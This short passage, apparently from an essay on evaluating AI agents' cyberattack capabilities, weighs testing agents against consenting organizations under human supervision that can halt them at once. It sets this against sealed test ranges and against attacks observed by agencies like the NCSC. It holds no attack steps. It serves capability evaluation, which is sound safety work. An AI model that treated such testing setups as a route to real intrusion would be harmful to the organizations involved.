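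The most realistic option is to attack organizations that have agreed to it, as human penetration testers do, with people watching who can stop the agent at once. The agent would then face the real staff, defenses and configurations that sealed ranges lack, but this would be slow and expensive, and few organizations would volunteer for hundreds of attempts. Testers can also compare their predictions with the attacks that agencies such as the NCSC observe. If attackers achieve something that the testers' models couldn't do in a sealed range, the testers can look for the tool, budget or freedom that made the difference.
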